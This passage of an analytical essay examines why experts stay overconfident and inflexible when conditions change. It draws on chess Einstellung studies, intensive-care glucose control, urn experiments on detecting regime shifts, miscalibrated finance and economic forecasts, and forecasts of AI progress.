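The last column of the table connects this stubbornness to calibration. Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates to 12 other experts, most of them around master level, and asked what percentage of players at each rank would find the shorter one. The experts expected 59% of candidate masters to find it, but none did. One remarked that no master would miss it. For the four harder positions in the second experiment, the same experts predicted success rates of 97%, 89% and 73%, but the true figures were 92%, 69% and 35%. Their predictions were least accurate where the familiar move did the most damage, as you would expect if they had not accounted for its effect.

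These experts already knew the answer, and a solution looks easier once you have seen it, so hindsight may explain some of the error. The researchers also didn't ask the players how likely their own answers were to be right. But the players who failed seem to have been very sure of their answers. Scientific American describes one who, when told that the quick mate had been there all along, insisted that it must have been a different problem because he would have noticed such a simple solution. Someone who asked a master how far to trust another master's answer would have got a number that was much too high.

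### Why the better solution stays hidden

Experts keep using familiar solutions partly because these come to mind faster. Gordon Logan's instance theory, one of several that Bilalić and colleagues consider, treats recall as a race between memories of past cases. Suppose a player has stored 90 cases in which a smothered mate worked and 10 in which the rarer mate did, and each memory is equally likely to be recalled first. The smothered mate comes to mind first 90% of the time, even when the rarer mate is better. Practice also makes procedures automatic, so people carry them out quickly and with little effort but find them hard to interrupt once the usual features of a problem have triggered them.

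This simple race doesn't explain everything the players did. In the harder positions of the second experiment, international masters and grandmasters saw the better move immediately in half the cases, without first noticing the supposedly more familiar one. Candidate masters did so in only 9% of cases. Bilalić and colleagues think the best players store patterns in finer detail, so a small difference on the board can bring a rare solution to mind.

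Slow recall also doesn't explain why players who are deliberately looking for an alternative still can't see it. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) recorded the eye movements of candidate masters. The players said they were searching for a shorter mate, and apparently believed it, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate. A familiar idea draws attention to the features that fit it, and seeing those features makes the idea look even better. The effect continued even when the smothered mate was no longer possible. Players who had first seen the position with both mates took 78 seconds to solve the version with only the short mate, while equally strong players who had not seen the earlier position took 37.

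Bilalić and colleagues suspect that the same mechanism causes many other biases, such as doctors overlooking symptoms that don't fit their first diagnosis. That seems plausible, but their eye-movement evidence comes only from chess.

Experts also keep using a familiar solution because it still works, so they see no sign that anything is wrong. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) compared positions where the familiar move was good but second best with positions where it was a blunder. When it was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved elsewhere. But players have to be able to see the mistake. In one of the harder positions from the second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, the familiar move led to a forced loss, yet only 13% of candidate masters found the better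 one.

A solution that still works can also make an expert's record look excellent, even when a better one exists. Suppose a doctor's usual treatment cures 70% of patients, and the doctor tells each of them that the chance of a cure is 70%. If a new treatment cures 85%, the doctor's forecasts for the old one are still well calibrated. But the doctor wrongly believes that the old treatment is the best available, and treating more patients with it will not reveal the mistake.

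### Does more expertise make people less flexible?

The management scholar Erik Dane gave the name "cognitive entrenchment" to the general worry that knowledge makes experts rigid. In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, Dane (2010) defines it as a high level of stability in a person's schemas for a field, meaning their organised knowledge of its concepts and how they relate. Desai (2022) explains in *Experience as a Double-Edged Sword* that experts strengthen the links between parts of their knowledge each time they apply it, until they treat new problems in the old way out of habit.

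Dane argues that experts can avoid this. People whose surroundings often surprise them have to keep questioning what causes what, and so do people who regularly turn their attention to tasks outside their field.

In the best-known experiment on this question, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg (1989) had expert and novice bridge players play against a computer under changed rules. The experts still played better overall, but changes to the game's deep structure disrupted them more than the novices, while changes to how the game looked disrupted the novices more. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) reports a similar result from accountancy. After reading about a tax law that disallowed certain standard deductions, expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply it correctly.

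Bilalić and colleagues object that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts. They object similarly to a study in which waitresses and bartenders were unusually bad at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted glass. On this view, such experiments show only that skill transfers poorly from one task to another. A more controlled replication of the glass study found the opposite of the original result.

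The objection is fair if the question is whether experts are rigid within their own field. It matters less for someone who relies on an expert while conditions change, because a real change can replace the old game with a new one, as Frensch and Sternberg did, while the expert keeps the same job and perhaps the same confidence. The objection also applies poorly to the accountants, since keeping up with new tax law is part of their work.

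The chess results are better evidence against the idea that expertise itself causes rigidity. The stronger the players were, the less often they got stuck on the familiar mate, and none of the six grandmasters did. Bilalić and colleagues also gave the position with both mates to some players weaker than candidate masters, and all of them failed. Experts lost much of their advantage over weaker players, but knowing less didn't help at any level. The researchers conclude that the way to avoid inflexibility is to gain more expertise.

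That is reasonable advice to a chess player, but it doesn't mean grandmasters are immune. Six is a small sample, and the curve the researchers fitted to all their results gives an average grandmaster only a 64% chance of finding the short mate. Difficulty also matters. In the easiest position of the second experiment, every expert found the best move, while fewer than half of the average players did.

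Their third experiment comes closest to testing a change in conditions. Twelve specialists in one line of play saw three similar positions. In the first, a standard plan worked. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square and the plan failed, an exception they already knew. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had moved too, and the plan worked again. All twelve solved the first two positions. Four of the five grandmasters solved the third, but none of the seven other players did. Most of the players mentioned the right plan and then dismissed it. They had learned a sound exception to a rule and kept applying it when the reason for it no longer held.

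Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Desai studied the managers of English Premier League football teams from 1996 to 2019 and found that those with no previous experience and those with a great deal got better results than those in between. This could mean that entrenchment sets in early and that deep expertise eventually outweighs it. But clubs tend not to rehire managers who lose, so those who last long enough to become very experienced may have been better from the start.

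### Routine and adaptive expertise

Two people who have practised a skill for equally long can differ greatly in how prepared they are for change. In *Two Courses of Expertise*, Hatano and Inagaki (1984) define a routine expert as someone who has become fast and accurate at a procedure without understanding why it works. An adaptive expert also understands what the procedure acts on, and so can judge which variations will work or invent a new procedure when the old one fails.

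Their example of a routine expert is an amateur gardener who has followed instructions to grow the same flowers many times in a greenhouse with automatic temperature control. An experienced farmer has had to deal with odd weather and plant disease, and has learned a lot about plants by doing so. While the greenhouse keeps working, the gardener's results may be just as good as the farmer's.

Hatano and Inagaki suggest that three things determine which kind of expertise people develop. The first is how much their materials and surroundings vary, since variation forces people to modify what they do and lets them see the results. The second is how much depends on success, because people working for a reward tend to stick to the safe, conventional method. The third is whether the people around them value understanding or only prompt results. Hatano and Inagaki admit that there was little evidence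 for these claims, and their own experiment on rewards is only indirectly relevant. In it, students who expected their translation of a letter to be evaluated looked up more words in the dictionary but did less to work out what the letter implied.

This complicates the case for trusting experts who learned in regular environments with quick feedback, Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for reliable intuition. A greenhouse meets both conditions, so a gardener could become highly skilled there, and well calibrated about which plants will flower, without learning anything that would help if the heating failed.

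*A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise* (Green, Rao and Rothschild, 2016) shows how narrow a skill with probabilities can be. Writers, analysts and executives at the sports network ESPN forecast basketball play-offs, in which the first team to win four games takes the series. They gave a probability for each of the seven possible games and another for the whole series. Their series probability was typically within 5 percentage points of the one implied by their game probabilities, compared with 10 points for readers of an ESPN blog.

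Months later, the researchers gave the experts the same problem in disguise. Seven jars held black and red marbles in proportions that matched each expert's earlier game probabilities, and the question was how likely it was that at least four of seven draws, one from each jar, would be black. On average, the experts were twice as inconsistent as before. When every jar held 95 black marbles out of 100, most of them put the chance at 95%, although it is over 99.98%. They seem to have learned what play-off series look like without learning how the probabilities combine. (In the basketball task they had produced the seven starting numbers themselves, which may have made consistency easier.)

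Routines still work best for many problems. Laureiro-Martínez and Brusoni (2018), in *Cognitive flexibility and adaptive decision-making*, asked experienced decision makers to think aloud while solving different kinds of problems. The best performers used quick, habitual thinking on well-defined problems and switched to slow deliberation on the others. Switching this way only helps people who can tell which kind of problem they face, and the chess players thought they were facing one they had already solved.

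### A medical practice that outlived its evidence

Severe illness often raises blood sugar. In 2001, researchers in Leuven, Belgium, reported a trial of 1,548 patients in one surgical intensive care unit. Doctors used insulin to hold some patients' blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre, and fewer of those patients died. This "tight control" risks hypoglycaemia, or blood sugar that is too low. A second trial at the same hospital, with 1,200 non-surgical patients, found no reduction in deaths. Even so, many professional organisations recommended tight control largely because of these two trials, according to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*. *Quantity Over Quality* reports that an American programme for improving surgical care also made it an official measure of quality.

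In 2009, a larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, found that tight blood sugar control increased deaths. Two American specialist associations changed their recommended target that year. The Brazilian Diabetes Society's *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients* gives 140 to 180 as the range NICE-SUGAR favoured.

*Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) examined what doctors then did, using records of 353,464 patients in 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. Before the first Leuven trial, 17% of patients had blood sugar in the tight range. Afterwards, that share grew by 1.7% of its value every three months, a pace that would have taken it to more than 25% by 2009. After NICE-SUGAR, the share did not change. The researchers concluded that doctors had adopted tight control slowly and then abandoned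 it little or not at all.

That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Niven and colleagues classified patients by their most extreme reading on the first day, which doesn't show what the doctors were aiming for and misses anything they changed later in the stay. The rate of hypoglycaemia also fell by 22% immediately after NICE-SUGAR. This suggests doctors did respond to the trial, perhaps by taking more care to avoid very low readings.

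The Einstellung effect is at most part of the explanation, since a doctor may also be following a hospital protocol or trying to meet an official target. But the doctors, like the chess players, had an old solution that appeared to work. If a treatment raises deaths from 25 to 28 in every 100 patients, a doctor who treats 100 such patients a year would see three more deaths on average, but chance alone commonly moves the yearly total by four in either direction. It takes a large trial to detect a harm of that size.

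Resistance to change can also protect patients. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* found that intensive care units in those countries had never adopted tight control, despite the recommendations, so they had little to abandon when NICE-SUGAR appeared. The evidence that tight control saved lives came from one trial in a single unit, and a second trial at the same hospital had not confirmed it, though an observer in 2008 might still have called the Australian and New Zealand units slow to accept new evidence.

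## How well do people notice that conditions have changed?

The chess masters and doctors who stuck to old solutions had little reason to suspect that anything was wrong. But people misjudge evidence of change even when they know change is possible and are watching for it. They tend to react about as strongly to a surprising result when it is poor evidence of change as when it is good evidence. This makes them too quick to see change where it is rare and the evidence is noisy, and too slow where it is common and the evidence is clear.

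A regime shift is a change in the process that generates what people observe. In the late 1970s, for example, the American bicycle maker Schwinn thought the mountain bike was a fad and lost its lead in the market. But most things that look like fads are fads, so Schwinn's judgement may have been reasonable at the time. To show that someone reacted too slowly, you need to know what they should have believed given the evidence they had, which researchers can work out in an experiment.

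### The two-urn task

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, used two imaginary urns of red and blue balls. One urn is mostly red and the other is equally skewed towards blue, so if the red urn is 60% red, the blue urn is 60% blue. A computer starts with the red urn. Before every draw, including the first, there is a fixed chance $q$ that it switches to the blue urn, where it stays. Participants see each ball but not which urn it came from, and after each draw they state the probability that the computer has switched.

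The researchers tell participants $q$ and the contents of both urns. The signal strength, $d$, is how many times more likely a blue ball is to come from the blue urn than from the red one. It is 1.5 if the urns are split 60/40 and 9 if they are split 90/10.

Suppose the first two balls are blue. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 trials in two environments. The noisy, stable one has $d = 1.5$ and $q = 5\%$, and the clear, unstable one has $d = 9$ and $q = 10\%$.

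| What the computer did | Noisy, stable: trials | With two blue balls | Clear, unstable: trials | With two blue balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched before the first draw | 500 | 180 | 1,000 | 810 |
| Switched before the second draw | 475 | 114 | 900 | 81 |
| Did not switch | 9,025 | 1,444 | 8,100 | 81 |

In the noisy, stable environment, two blue balls come up in 1,738 trials, and the computer has switched in 294 of them, or 17%. In the clear, unstable environment, it has switched in 891 of 972, or 92%. The general formula for the odds of a switch after two blue balls is

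$$\frac{q\,d^2 + q(1-q)\,d}{(1-q)^2}$$

The first term on top stands for a switch before the first draw, when both balls came from the blue urn and each contributes a factor of $d$. The second stands for a switch between the draws, when only the second ball did. The bottom line is the chance of no switch. Massey and Wu used twelve environments in their main experiment, and the formula gives these probabilities of a switch after two blue balls:

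| Urns | $q$ = 2% | $q$ = 5% | $q$ = 10% | $q$ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 ($d$ = 1.5) | 7% | 17% | 31% | 52% |
| 75/25 ($d$ = 3) | 20% | 40% | 59% | 78% |
| 90/10 ($d$ = 9) | 65% | 83% | 92% | 96% |

So the same two balls can justify almost any belief, depending on which environment they came from. The calculation also shows that noticing a change late isn't always a mistake. In the top left environment, it takes seven blue balls in a row from the start to bring the correct probability of a switch above 50%. Even the blue urn produces a run of seven less than 3% of the time, so someone who reasoned perfectly would still miss many of the switches there.

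### Similar answers in different environments

Suppose a participant says 60% after two blue balls in both environments above. She overreacts by 43 percentage points in the noisy, stable one and underreacts by 32 in the clear, unstable one. If she gives this answer equally often in each, the computer will have switched in about 54% of those cases, so her pooled record will look fairly well calibrated.

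Massey and Wu call this pattern system neglect. People respond mainly to the signals, and too little to how reliable the signals are and how often the environment changes. The idea comes from work by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky in 1992 on coins that land on one side 70% of the time. If you don't know which side a coin favours, 4 heads in 5 tosses makes it 93% likely that the coin favours heads, while 32 heads in 60 tosses makes it 97% likely. But people find 4 out of 5 more convincing, because they pay more attention to the proportion of heads than to the number of tosses. Koehler and colleagues' case-based account describes much the same habit, in which experts judge the case at hand and neglect the base rate.

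System neglect is a claim about how people's reactions differ between environments. People could underreact in every environment and still show system neglect, as long as they underreacted most where the evidence for change was strongest.

### Three experiments

In the main experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago judged 18 trials of ten balls each, with $q$ and the contents of the urns on the screen throughout. They had typically taken three courses in mathematics or statistics, and a version of the Brier score determined their pay. They underreacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 environments, and most in the clearest and least stable one. There, a blue ball should have raised their probability by a median of 23 points, but it rose by 12. In the noisiest and most stable environment, it should have risen by 6 points but rose by 2.

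These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The shortfall in points was larger in the clear environment, but the proportional shortfall was larger in the noisy one, where participants moved only about 40% as far as they should have, compared with about half as far in the clear one. Massey and Wu got better evidence by fitting a model to all the answers that allows for people giving $q$ and $d$ the wrong weight. In the best fit, participants treated the background chance of a switch as 1.7 times its true size when $q$ was 2%, and as half its true size when $q$ was 20%. They treated a blue ball that should have multiplied the odds by 1.5 as multiplying them by about 2.1, and one that should have multiplied them by 9 as multiplying them by about 5.6.

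Careless answering could produce a similar pattern. When the correct answer is close to 100%, nearly all mistakes are too low, and when it is close to 0%, nearly all are too high. Massey and Wu therefore gave 32 undergraduates sequences of six balls for which the correct answer was always near 40%, 50% or 60%. For example, the probability of a change is about 41% after three reds followed by three blues in a noisy, stable environment. It is about the same after red, red, blue, red, blue, red in a clear, unstable one, although that sequence looks much less like a change. Participants still gave higher probabilities when the sequence looked like a change but the environment made one unlikely. Of the 32 participants, 29 erred mostly in the direction that system neglect predicts.

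Another 50 students only had to predict the colour of the next ball, which removes any difficulty with stating probabilities. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for perfect reasoning, and they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. The best strategy is to start predicting blue once a switch is more likely than not. On average, students first predicted blue when the chance of a switch was only 11% in the noisiest, most stable environment, but 90% in the clearest, least stable one.

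The 90% figure somewhat exaggerates how slow they were. In that environment, a single blue ball at the start of a trial raises the correct probability from 20% to 69%, so the probability would usually be well above 50% by the time even a perfect forecaster started predicting blue. No similar effect accounts for the 11% figure.

### Does practice help?

Participants in these experiments moved to a new environment after almost every trial, so they had little chance to get used to any of them. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) tested whether experience would correct the bias. They assigned 240 students to the same twelve environments, 20 to each. Every student did 20 trials in one environment and learned after each trial whether and when the switch had happened.

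The bias shrank only modestly. System neglect predicts which of two environments will show more underreaction, and this prediction was right for 43 of 48 pairs over the whole experiment and 40 of 48 over the last four trials.

Li and colleagues found no overall improvement between students' first four trials and their last four when they compared earnings with what perfect reasoning would have earned from the same balls. Students did earn more in the later trials, but some trials are easier than others, and the comparison adjusts for this. On this measure, 131 of the 240 students improved, about as many as you would expect by chance. Students' probabilities did get modestly closer to the correct ones, and an earlier draft, Li, Massey and Wu (2013), reported that average performance improved. Given these mixed results, any general benefit of practice is probably small. The clearest gains came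 in environments with 90/10 urns, where students learned to react more strongly to a blue ball.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition include quick, clear feedback, which these students had. But feedback that is clear about one trial can still lead people to the wrong conclusion about the next. Li and colleagues studied this using a simple rule that adds a fixed amount to the probability after each blue ball and another, usually negative, after each red one. With well-chosen amounts, the rule comes close to perfect reasoning. The best increase after a blue ball is 5 points in the noisiest, most stable environment and 58 points in the clearest, least stable one.

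They then asked which amounts would have earned the most in a single trial, and how well those amounts would have done in other trials from the same environment. With 90/10 urns and a 2% chance of switching, the best rule for one trial was to go up 50 points after blue and down 27 after red. On other trials, it earned an average of 76 cents out of a possible 80. With 75/25 urns and a 10% chance of switching, the best rule for one trial with a very early switch was to go up 38 points after blue and up 20 after red, so a student who learned it would become surer of a switch whatever colour came next. On other trials, its results ranged from a gain of 77 cents to a loss of 64.

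Students learned more in environments where the lesson from one trial applied to the next. But money was also easier to earn in those environments, and with only twelve environments in the study, it is hard to separate the two explanations. Li and colleagues suggest that people might learn more from reviewing several cases together, because the chance features of individual cases would then partly cancel out.

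### Why people treat different environments alike

In a brain-imaging study also called *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2025) gave the urn task to 30 people and control tasks, such as typing in numbers shown on a screen, to another 60. The urn-task participants behaved much as earlier participants had. In the fitted model, they treated a 1% chance of switching as 3.7% and a 10% chance as 6.5%, so a tenfold difference became less than twofold.

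People who neglected the chance of switching were not especially likely to neglect the strength of the signal, and the scans linked the two to different parts of the brain. Activity in a network of frontal and parietal areas tracked each person's sensitivity to signal strength, though only when a blue ball appeared. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, tracked sensitivity to the chance of switching. This fits the idea that people can fail at either part of the problem separately. But the ventromedial link was a barely significant correlation of about 0.38 among 29 people, so it needs repeating.

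The journal eLife published its reviewers' comments with the final version of *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*. One reviewer accepted that participants distinguished too little between environments, but doubted that the experiment showed why. Participants might have reasoned badly with probabilities given as percentages, as many people do. They might also have shaded their answers towards 50%, or pulled each environment's numbers towards the average across environments. The chances of switching were 1%, 5% and 10%, and participants treated them as about 4%, 5% and 6.5%, as a pull towards the average would produce.

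The earlier experiments answer some of this. The students who predicted colours gave no percentages, so they had none to shade towards 50%. Those in the learning experiment each saw only one environment, so they had no others to average it with, and the pattern still appeared, though somewhat weaker. But they may have brought expectations from everyday life about how often things change, and every participant got the description of the urns in numbers. The reason for the pattern matters when choosing a fix. If percentages cause the problem, a table of counts like the one above might help, but it would do little for people who don't think about the environment.

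### What the urns leave out

Similar patterns appear in less artificial tasks. In *Demand Forecasting Behavior* (2011), people who forecast a series of numbers overreacted to their own errors in stable environments and underreacted in unstable ones. The overreaction hurt their performance more. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence in sports betting and financial markets as well as in experiments. This makes it less likely that the problem is limited to students in urn experiments, though the study didn't test whether people notice regime shifts.

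The pattern in people's beliefs does not always appear in their decisions. Seifert, Ulu and Guha (2023), in *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts*, studied prices in experimental insurance markets. The prices showed the pattern only when participants initially thought a shift unlikely. When participants thought one likely, changes in their willingness to take risks offset the error in their beliefs.

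People can also follow changing conditions rather well. In *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* (2024), 96 people tracked hidden quantities that often jumped without warning. Their estimates correlated with the best possible ones at 0.96 for magnitudes and 0.80 for probabilities. This is compatible with system neglect, because estimates can rise and fall with the best possible ones while still moving too far or not far enough.

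Real experts face a harder problem than the urn task in that nobody tells them $q$ or $d$. They have to estimate both from the same results they are trying to interpret. If a doctor's predictions start to fail, the cause may be bad luck, in which case she should change little, or a new kind of patient, in which case she should change a lot. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* (2021) points out that earlier models of learning usually took either the noise or the rate of change as known, which hides this difficulty. Some forecasting algorithms avoid part of it by assuming a fixed chance of switching.

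The task also makes a change easier to recognise, because participants know that there are exactly two urns and what is in each, while an expert may meet conditions that nobody has described. Participants also have no stake in the red urn. By contrast, Massey and Wu suggest that a shopkeeper who depends on walk-in customers may be slower than an online seller to accept that trade has moved online.

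However, most participants in these experiments were students with about an hour of practice at an unfamiliar game. An expert with years in one field may have a good sense of how often it changes and which signs to trust, and none of the experiments tested this. But experts learn this from past changes, and someone whose field has been stable for their whole career will have seen very few.

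## Do experts correct their confidence after being wrong, and does training help?

Experts often become less confident after a wrong forecast, but rarely enough to become well calibrated. In some studies, criticism made them more confident. In forecasting tournaments on world politics, less than an hour of training made volunteers more accurate and less overconfident. It is much less clear that such training prepares anyone for a change in conditions.

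### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Stock market forecasters find out exactly how far off they were, and many soon forecast again. Deaves, Lüders and Schröder (2010), in *The dynamics of overconfidence*, found that these forecasters widened their ranges after a failure as much as they narrowed them after a success. They count this as some degree of rational learning, but adjusting equally in both directions can't produce good calibration.

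Suppose Dan gives 80% ranges, and widens his range by two points after each miss and narrows it by two points after each hit. His range keeps shrinking as long as hits outnumber misses and settles only when the two are equally common, so his "80%" ranges end up containing the truth half the time. To settle at 80%, where there are four hits for every miss, Dan would have to widen his range four times as much after a miss as he narrows it after a hit.

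Deaves and colleagues also found that market experience made forecasters more overconfident, mainly because their knowledge deteriorated. An expert whose knowledge goes out of date can become more overconfident without feeling any surer.

*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed individual chief financial officers of American companies through a quarterly survey run by Duke University. The survey asked them to predict the return of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the next year. It also asked for a low figure that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a 1-in-10 chance of rising above, which together make an 80% range.

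Across 14,800 forecasts, the finance chiefs expected an average return of 5.0% a year, which matched the market's actual return. But their ranges were 14 percentage points wide on average, when the history of the index since 1950 implies a width of about 41. Only 31.5% of the ranges contained the actual return. That share fell from 37% up to the middle of 2011 to 24% afterwards, so it did not improve over a decade of surveys.

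For 4,643 of these forecasts, the data include the same person's forecast a year later. After a miss, the next range was 2.0 points wider on average, and after a hit it was 5.6 points narrower. Misses made up 72% of the total, so the two adjustments almost cancelled out.

Even the widening after a miss may be only partly due to learning. A finance chief's range varies from one survey to the next for reasons unrelated to past results, and narrow ranges miss more often. After an unusually narrow range, the next one will probably be wider even if he learned nothing from the miss. Only about half of those who missed widened their range the next time, roughly what this explanation predicts. Those who widened it were right 29% of the time on their next forecast, compared with 19% for those who didn't.

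The finance chiefs who most needed to adjust their ranges did so least. Boutros and colleagues grouped all the chiefs by the average width of their first four ranges and looked at how each group reacted to later misses.

| Average width of first four ranges | Widening after a later miss | As a share of the earlier width |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 points | 0.3 points | 3% |
| 10 to 20 points | 1.5 points | 8% |
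| Over 20 points | 7.4 points | 24% |

Finance chiefs also reacted less to misses with practice. They widened their ranges by about 3 points when their first forecast missed, but by the ninth forecast a miss had no effect. If each miss widened the range by 2 points, someone with a typical range would have needed about fourteen misses in a row to reach the right width.

Boutros and colleagues explain both patterns with a model in which people hold beliefs, more or less firmly, about how much the market varies. For example, an executive might expect returns to vary with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, which gives an 80% range about 14.6 points wide. The market then lands 17 points from his forecast. If he treats his belief as worth ten years of data, the new year counts for one part in eleven and his range grows to 19.4 points. If he treats it as worth a hundred years, his range grows only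 to 15.2 points. Each year also makes his belief firmer, so later surprises change it less. The researchers inferred this firmness from how narrow the finance chiefs' ranges were, and didn't measure it separately.

Using earlier data from the same survey, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey found in *Managerial Miscalibration* that executives who were miscalibrated about the stock market were similarly miscalibrated about their own firms.

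### Economists one quarter and two years ahead

Since 1968, the Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked American economists how likely growth, inflation and other figures are to fall within certain ranges, such as growth of 1–2% or 2–3%. Campbell and Moore examined 16,559 of these forecasts. The economists had decades of regular feedback between them, yet they were 53% confident on average and right only 23% of the time (The Irish Times, 2024). When they were 100% confident, they were right about two times in three.

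An average over all forecasts hides how much the economists' overconfidence depended on how far ahead they were forecasting. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), from the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, compared the economists' squared errors with the variance implied by their own probabilities. A ratio of 1 would mean that their stated uncertainty matched their errors. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the ratio was between 2 and 4. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range would contain the truth about 64% of the time at a ratio of 2 and 48% at a ratio of 4. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below 1, so the errors were somewhat smaller than the economists' probabilities implied.

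The long-range figures are uncertain. For inflation, chance alone could explain the apparent overconfidence, and for growth the evidence is clear only at the longest horizons. The result also depends heavily on how researchers turn a few broad ranges into a full probability distribution. But the pattern fits Kahneman and Klein's suspicion about financial analysts' long-term judgements.

### When criticism makes experts surer

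In *The Fragility of Experts*, Kang and Kim (2022) argue that negative feedback threatens experts' sense of being experts, and that they respond by making more precise predictions to reassure themselves and others. They tested this in six studies. In the laboratory studies, baseball fans and people who didn't follow the sport predicted the results of pitches, and investors and students judged start-ups from videos of their sales pitches. *Expertise as a Liability*, a summary from Kim's university, Rutgers, gives the share of predictions that were too precise.

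| | Before negative feedback | After negative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (fans and investors) | 16.3% | 27.1% |
| Novices | 22.4% | 13.2% |

Experts started out better calibrated than novices but ended up worse. According to CUHK Business School's *When Experts Become Liabilities*, experts became more overprecise when criticism came from other experts or from actual results, but not when it came from novices.

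But everyone in these experiments got the same negative feedback, regardless of how well they had done. A baseball fan who predicted most pitches correctly was still told he had done badly. Kang accepts that some participants may have felt frustrated or stopped trying. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how experts react to criticism than of how they react to real mistakes.

Kang and Kim also looked at real decisions. In 408 Major League Baseball games, umpires seemed to become more certain in their calls after a confrontation in which they threw out a player or coach. Such a confrontation challenges an umpire's authority, but it doesn't show that the umpire had been wrong.

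Kang and Kim drew their other real-world evidence from the same Duke survey that Boutros and colleagues used, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that when the market had done worse than finance chiefs projected, the chance that the chiefs' next forecast would be overly precise rose by 26%.

The teams may disagree partly because they counted different things as bad news. A return can be lower than the forecast and still fall inside the range, and Boutros and colleagues found that ranges narrowed after returns that landed inside them. When returns fell below the whole range, finance chiefs widened their next range by 4.1 points in the raw data. After the researchers adjusted for differences between forecasters and between survey dates, the estimated change was about zero. So the survey results don't show clearly how finance chiefs react to a disappointing market, although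 they don't become well calibrated on either account.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Stock returns vary a lot, but they have varied by roughly the same amount for decades. Artificial intelligence has been a much less stable subject for forecasters. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with what different groups had expected. By his account, the general public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

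| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
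| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most on both test scores. He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on the tests as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when on the recent trend it is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He says that he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

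Todd's first difficulty is a real-life version of the urn problem. Splitting the difference is a natural response and gives a reasonable average, but if the only likely outcomes are a fast trend and a slow one, a forecast halfway between them will be wrong either way. The forecaster can still be well calibrated by giving a probability to each trend.

Some forecasts of AI progress were more accurate. Epoch AI, a research group, looked at a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 and found that the median forecast was close to the result on most tests. Respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Todd had forecast only 32% for a year later. The survey's one large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. An earlier survey of 352 AI scientists also held up well for a time. Asterisk's *Through a Glass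 Darkly* reviewed the survey's 32 milestones in 2023 and concluded that the scientists had, on the whole, got the pace of progress "just right".

Some forecasts about the effects of AI have erred in the other direction. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that computers would read scans better than any human and that radiology would disappear as a profession within five years. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton said that faster and cheaper readings had led to more scans instead of fewer radiologists. He also said he had based his idea of the job on one former student, who "didn't particularly like people" and did nothing but interpret scans. This resembles the mistake Koehler and colleagues describe, of judging from a single case and neglecting the class it belongs to.

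In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania argues that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right, but that the disruption they expected to follow hasn't arrived. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effects on employment or economic output so far, as he and most other forecasters expected. So assuming that everything to do with AI will happen sooner than people say is too simple a way to correct for past errors.

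### One mistake or twenty?

Failed forecasts that all depend on the same thing may amount to a single mistake, so a long list of them doesn't necessarily prove bad calibration.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will keep improving at its faster pace. She is asked about twenty tests and believes AI will reach the target score on each only if that pace continues, so she gives each target a probability of 30%. The pace continues, and AI reaches all twenty targets. If the tests were unrelated, a calibrated forecaster would have about a one in 29 billion chance of seeing this result. Because they all depend on the same trend, the chance is 30%.

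Todd's comparison is therefore good evidence that most forecasters erred in the same direction during those 18 months, but much weaker evidence that the probabilities they give are generally too extreme, because revenue, test scores and task lengths all rose with the same wave of progress. Todd also made five formal forecasts with ranges. Three results fell inside the range or looked likely to, and the other two were far above it, but five linked forecasts can't show whether his ranges are too narrow.

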